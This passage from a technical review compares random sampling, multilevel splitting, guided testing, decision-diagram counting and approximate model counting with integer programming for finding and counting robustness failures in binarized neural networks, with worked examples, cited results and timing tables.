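Sampling does much worse when the budget lets every pixel change slightly. For example, a first-layer neuron might have 784 weights of ±1 and a pre-activation 1 above its threshold. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, changing every pixel by the full budget in the direction that lowers the sum reduces the pre-activation by 3.92, so the neuron switches.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel's change is uniform between −0.005 and +0.005, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 0.08. A fall of 1 is more than 12 standard deviations and has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, which can move in only one direction. No realistic number of random draws would switch this neuron. An integer program includes the weights, so its solver can move all 784 pixels at once in the directions that lower the sum.

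Random changes can switch neurons that are very close to their thresholds, so sampling may find failures that depend only on those neurons. But a region can easily contain failures that an attacker could exploit but random testing would never find.

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, try to find more mispredictions by sampling only the edge of the region, because larger changes are more likely to cause them. For 784-pixel images, this should barely differ from sampling the whole region uniformly, because 99.96% of the volume of a 784-dimensional ball is within 1% of the radius from the surface. Bit flips are similar: 97% of the images in the 100-pixel example have exactly three flips. Sampling the edge also doesn't help with the main difficulty, which is choosing the right direction.

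Downing and Bultan discard a random input if it is within the budget of two reference inputs with different labels, because its right label is uncertain. This rule would also be useful in an integer program. For bit flips, the number of differences from another reference input is a linear function, so one inequality per neighbouring reference input would enforce the rule.

Testing on random samples requires a rule for draws that fall outside the valid pixel range. Rejecting these draws keeps the distribution uniform but wastes many samples. Moving each invalid pixel to the nearest valid value finds more failures, but the draws are then not uniform, so their failure rate no longer estimates the region's.

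### When sampling is the better choice

Sampling works well when failures are common, as they are in some BNNs. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) counted failures around 30 MNIST test images shrunk to 100 black-and-white pixels. When exactly three pixels were flipped, the four networks' average failure rates ranged from 15% to 22%. At a rate of 15%, 19 random samples give a 95% chance of finding a failure.

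Results vary a lot around these averages. Yang and colleagues, who built the SAT solver with checkable proofs, later used 960 searches from this work as a benchmark. No failure exists in 125 of them, and random sampling could establish that only by covering the whole region.

A rough calculation shows how rare a failure has to be for a solver to find it sooner than random sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, made five billion draws in about 20 minutes, or about four million a second, on an ordinary MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Kim and Luedtke's strongest integer program took 25.5 seconds on average, enough time for about 100 million draws. That many draws would have at least a 95% chance of finding any failure with a rate above roughly three in 100 million. The hardware and networks were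 different, so the true threshold could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Network size matters less for sampling than for integer programming, because each draw takes only one forward pass. Webb and colleagues took roughly an hour to draw five million inputs for an image network with about two million parameters.

Sampling also works without access to the weights, because the tester only needs the network's predictions. An integer program needs every weight and threshold, so someone testing a sealed device may have to sample. Running the device also avoids the translation errors, mishandled ties and solver tolerances that can produce false failures.

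### Reaching rare failures through near misses

Webb and colleagues use a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. It uses the margin to measure how close each input is to failing. In their main experiment, the method works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the region and calculate their margins.
2. Find the margin that the top 10% of inputs reach, make this the new level and discard every input below it.
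3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the region or lower the margin below the level.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of samples kept in each round. If nine rounds each keep 10%, the estimate is one in a billion. Computing it takes about 90 million forward passes, whereas plain sampling needs three billion for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

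The five-input example shows why multiplying the shares works. Of its 16 inputs, six have a margin of −6, three have −2 and seven have a positive margin. With the first level at −2, ten of the 16 inputs reach it. Seven of those ten fail, so the failure rate is 10/16 × 7/10 = 7/16.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact solvers had already shown that the network can violate 172 of the 500 properties tested and always satisfies the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws failed to find violations of eight of the 172, while splitting found violations of them all. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method falsely reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

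However, finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists. Webb and colleagues' method stops when the estimated failure rate falls below a chosen minimum, and treats the rate as zero. They acknowledge that it can miss failures rarer than that minimum, and that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the rate if an attacker chooses the inputs.

Their tests didn't include BNNs, and the published algorithm could get stuck on one. It works best when the margin varies continuously, but a BNN's margin takes relatively few values. Suppose 95% of 10,000 inputs have a margin of exactly −8 and the rest have a higher one. The top 10% then still includes inputs at −8, so the level stays at −8, the algorithm keeps every input, and the same round could repeat forever. Raising the level to the next attainable margin would let the algorithm continue. It also counts a margin of zero as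 a violation, so a BNN version would need to require a positive margin.

### Learning from earlier tests

A tester can also use the results so far to decide what to try next. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) does this with a tool called BayesWarp, which uses gradients to find the parts of an image that most affect the prediction and changes only those parts.

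BayesWarp fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the changes it has already tried. For any new change, the model predicts how far the network's confidence would shift from the original class to a chosen wrong class, and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. At each step, the tool generates 32 candidates and tests the one with the highest sum of predicted shift and uncertainty, so it tries unfamiliar changes as well as promising ones. When it reaches its limit for one wrong class, it moves on to the next.

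Duan and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset and allowed each method 10,000 changes per image. On LeNet-5, a small MNIST network, the best version of BayesWarp found failures for 49% of the images, while an earlier tool, ADAPT, found them for 24%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that version and another earlier tool, NSGen, both found failures for every image.

The failures BayesWarp finds are not directly comparable with those from an integer program, because BayesWarp counts any change in the prediction as a failure, sets no fixed norm bound on the perturbation, and lets pixel values go slightly outside their original range. It also relies on gradients, which can be misleading on a BNN.

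An exact search might be simpler on MNIST, where BayesWarp describes each change with a single number and so, apart from clipping and occasional random noise, lightens or darkens the whole selected region by the same amount. On a BNN, the breakpoint method that Goyal and Dutta use for single-shade patches could check every possible amount.

BayesWarp also doesn't estimate a failure rate. It favours changes that are likely to cause failures, so the share of its tests that fail is a poor guide to how often the network would fail on inputs from a stated distribution. Multilevel splitting favours near misses too, but corrects for this by recording the share of samples that survives each round.

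### Whether failures exist and how often they occur

An integer program gives the same answer, that a failure exists within three flips, whether a network fails on one of the 166,751 images in that range or on half of them. The failure rate is more useful if a faulty sensor flips pixels at random, but an attacker who chooses the pixels may need only one failure.

Baluta and colleagues argue that counting is more informative, because training is a statistical process and some failures are expected. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, go further and say that a failure almost surely exists in many practical applications. This is reasonable for large budgets, but the 125 benchmark searches without a failure show that it doesn't always hold for small ones.

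A failure rate also depends heavily on the distribution from which inputs are drawn. Baluta and colleagues tested networks trained to output a chosen class whenever an image contained a small trigger pattern. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.7% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible images that contained it. Most of those images look like static, so the first figure is a much better estimate of how often the trigger would work on real digits.

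Integer programming can count failures by excluding each one it finds and solving again, as in the example with seven failing pairs. But at a failure rate of 15%, the images with exactly three flips would include about 24,000 failures, each requiring another search. Counting failures is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting for BNNs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

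Random sampling gives good estimates of the failure rate p when failures are common. Estimating p to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384(1 − p)/p draws. That is roughly 2,200 draws when p is 15%, but 384 billion when p is one in a billion.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flow chart that checks input bits one at a time and ends in yes or no. Identical parts are stored only once, so a small diagram can represent a very large number of inputs.

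A single neuron has a compact diagram because the diagram only has to track how many of the inputs read so far match their weights. Suppose a neuron needs at least two matches out of three. If the first input matches, three of the four combinations of the other two turn the neuron on, and if it doesn't, only one does. The neuron is on for 3 + 1 = 4 of the eight possible combinations. The same addition works on larger diagrams, so counting is fast once the diagram exists.

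Combining the neurons is the difficult part. *BDD4BNN* (2021) builds one diagram for each class, and together these diagrams divide the region by the network's prediction. Zhang and colleagues extended this work and analysed networks with up to 784 inputs, four hidden layers and 200 hidden neurons in total.

Their tool works forwards from the allowed inputs to find the outputs that each layer can produce, as Kim and Luedtke's method for fixing neurons does. For a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, with a budget of two flips, the calculation took less than a second with this step but hadn't finished after eight hours without it.

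The next table gives times for two networks with 100 inputs. A worker is one of the parallel processes that share the calculation.

| Hidden layers | Budget (flips) | Images in region | One worker (s) | 39 workers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 2 | 5,051 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 50 and 20 | 3 | 166,751 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 50 and 20 | 4 | 4,087,976 | 39.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 and 50 | 2 | 5,051 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
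| 100 and 50 | 3 | 166,751 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 and 50 | 4 | 4,087,976 | 603.6 | 36.8 |

At four million forward passes a second, testing every image in even the largest of these regions would take about one second, so the diagrams are a slow way to get these counts.

Decision diagrams are more useful when the region is too large to test every input. For a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, Zhang and colleagues covered all 69 billion possible inputs in 111 seconds, using 39 workers. Testing every input at four million a second would take almost five hours. But the diagrams for this tiny network had 153 million nodes, and the analysis of a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons timed out after eight hours.

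Zhang and colleagues also use their finished diagram to find how many flips they can allow before the failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is zero, this is the largest number of flips at which the input is completely safe. A tester who can accept occasional failures can set the threshold higher.

### Approximate counts with a guarantee

Approximate counting uses a SAT solver and random parity constraints instead of building the whole diagram. Each constraint requires a randomly chosen group of input bits to contain an odd (or even) number of ones, which on average removes half of the solutions. With m constraints in place, the solver lists the n remaining solutions, and the estimated total is n × 2ᵐ.

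The seven failing pairs in the five-input network are (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4), (1, 5), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 5). Suppose the first random constraint requires an odd number of flips among inputs 1, 2 and 4. It leaves (1, 3), (1, 5), (2, 3) and (3, 4), so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. A second constraint, requiring an even number of flips among inputs 2 and 5, leaves (1, 3) and (3, 4), so the estimate is again 2 × 4 = 8.

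Counting failures in real networks requires a more careful encoding than searching for one. The formula contains many helper variables, and if one of them can be either true or false for a given input, that input appears as two solutions. This is harmless when looking for a single failure, but it would inflate the count. Baluta and colleagues therefore count distinct inputs and ignore differences in the helper variables. The tie defect would be more serious, because it would add false failures to the count.

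With repeated runs, the method guarantees that the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is an error tolerance, not the perturbation budget. Baluta et al. and Yang et al. both normally use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these values, if the true count is 1,000, the estimate is between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time.

This guarantee is too loose to support some of the comparisons that Baluta and colleagues make. They report that 11 of 16 networks trained on failure-inducing inputs had more failures within two flips than the original networks. But the averages in each pair differ by less than a factor of 1.9, and the guarantee allows two estimates of the same count to differ by a factor of 3.24. In a separate test, changing ε between 0.1 and 0.8 altered the counts by only about 10%, so the estimates are probably much more accurate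 than guaranteed. For two flips, though, 5,051 forward passes per image would have given the exact count.

Yang and colleagues compared several counters on the 960 benchmark searches, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

| Method | Searches counted |
|---|---|
| exact, with counts written as clauses (Ganak) | 424 |
| approximate, with counts written as clauses (ApproxMC) | 770 |
| approximate, with linear inequalities (ApproxMC-PB) | 816 |
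| approximate, with built-in counting (ApproxMC-BNN) | 868 |

In each of the 960 cases, the solver determined within 75 seconds whether a failure existed, so counting failures is clearly also harder in practice than detecting one. With checkable certificates, the number of completed counts fell from 868 to 827.

Baluta and colleagues correctly argue that random sampling needs too many draws when failures are rare, but failures were common in their main robustness tests. Sampling would have been practical even in a fairness test with up to 2⁶⁶ possible inputs. That test counted how often changing only a person's marital status would raise the network's predicted income from below to above $50,000. This happened for at least 0.13% of the possible inputs, so about 300,000 draws would estimate the rate to within 10%. The counter took 20 minutes at ε = 0.8 and almost nine hours at ε = 0.1. Counting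 has a real advantage only when the failure rate is tiny and the region is too large to test every input.

### Combining proofs with sampling

A solver can prove part of a region safe, which leaves a smaller part to sample. Ray and Thakkar published a method of this kind for computer programs in general in September 2026, but they didn't test it on neural networks.

The tool DiSE divides the possible inputs into regions based on the branches in the program's code. If a solver proves that the program behaves the same way throughout a region, DiSE needs no samples there. Otherwise, it can divide the region further or sample within it. At each step it chooses the action that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the computation it requires.

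Suppose the solver has proved every input safe except those in a region with probability w. The program's overall failure rate is then w times its failure rate in that region. To show that the overall rate is at most τ, the tester needs about 3w/τ draws from the region without a failure, compared with 3/τ from the whole distribution. If τ is one in a billion, proving all but a thousandth of the inputs safe cuts the number of draws from three billion to three million.

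In experiments, the combination wasn't always worthwhile. DiSE gave an exact answer for 59 of 126 benchmark programs, compared with 51 for a purely symbolic method. But its confidence interval was better than plain sampling's on 64 programs and worse on the other 62. In a separate test with an adjustable failure rate, plain sampling was more efficient once the rate exceeded about 1%.

Applying this to a BNN would be harder. DiSE can sample efficiently within a region if each of its boundaries involves only one input variable, as was always true in these experiments. A first-layer neuron usually combines hundreds of pixels, so dividing the inputs by neuron outputs would produce regions that are hard to sample and whose probabilities are hard to calculate.

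Dividing a bit-flip region by pixel would avoid both problems. In the 100-pixel example, an integer program could try to prove that no failure exists among the images where a particular pixel stays the same. If it succeeds, only 4,951 images remain, few enough to test them all.

A simpler way to combine the two methods is to draw random inputs for a few seconds before starting the solver. This would find a failure in the searches where failures are common. In the others, the solver could use the random input with the highest margin as its first incumbent.

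### What a direct comparison would need

No published experiment seems to run a MILP solver and random sampling on the same BNNs. Khalil and colleagues compare integer programming with a gradient attack, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer compare it with verifiers for full-precision networks. Webb and colleagues check sampling against answers from exact solvers, but not on BNNs.

A fair comparison would use the same trained networks, reference inputs, perturbation budgets and time limits for both methods. The perturbation budgets should range from ones where most inputs are safe to ones where most have failures, because the choice of budget could otherwise determine which method looks better. Both methods should also use the same grid of pixel values, and the tester should state the sampling distribution in advance.

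Sampling runs well on graphics processors, while MILP solvers mostly use CPUs, so a comparison on a single desktop computer could put either method at a disadvantage. It would help to report the cost of each run as well as its time. The solver's time should include building the constraints and end at the first positive margin.

For each method, the results should include:

- the number of regions in which it found a failure, after replaying each one on the network
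- the time to the first failure
- the number of regions it proved safe
- the number it left unsettled, with the 3/N limit for those where sampling found nothing.

The integer program should include Kim and Luedtke's extra constraints, since without them the solver would look slower than it needs to be. Multilevel splitting would be a useful third method because plain sampling is weakest on rare failures. For small regions, the comparison should also include testing every input.

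Yang and colleagues' tool produced approximate counts of failing inputs for 868 of the 960 benchmark searches. Dividing a count by the size of the region estimates the failure rate p, and random sampling takes 1/p draws on average to find the first failure. Sampling's expected performance on these searches can therefore be calculated from the counts, and only the integer programs would still have to be run.
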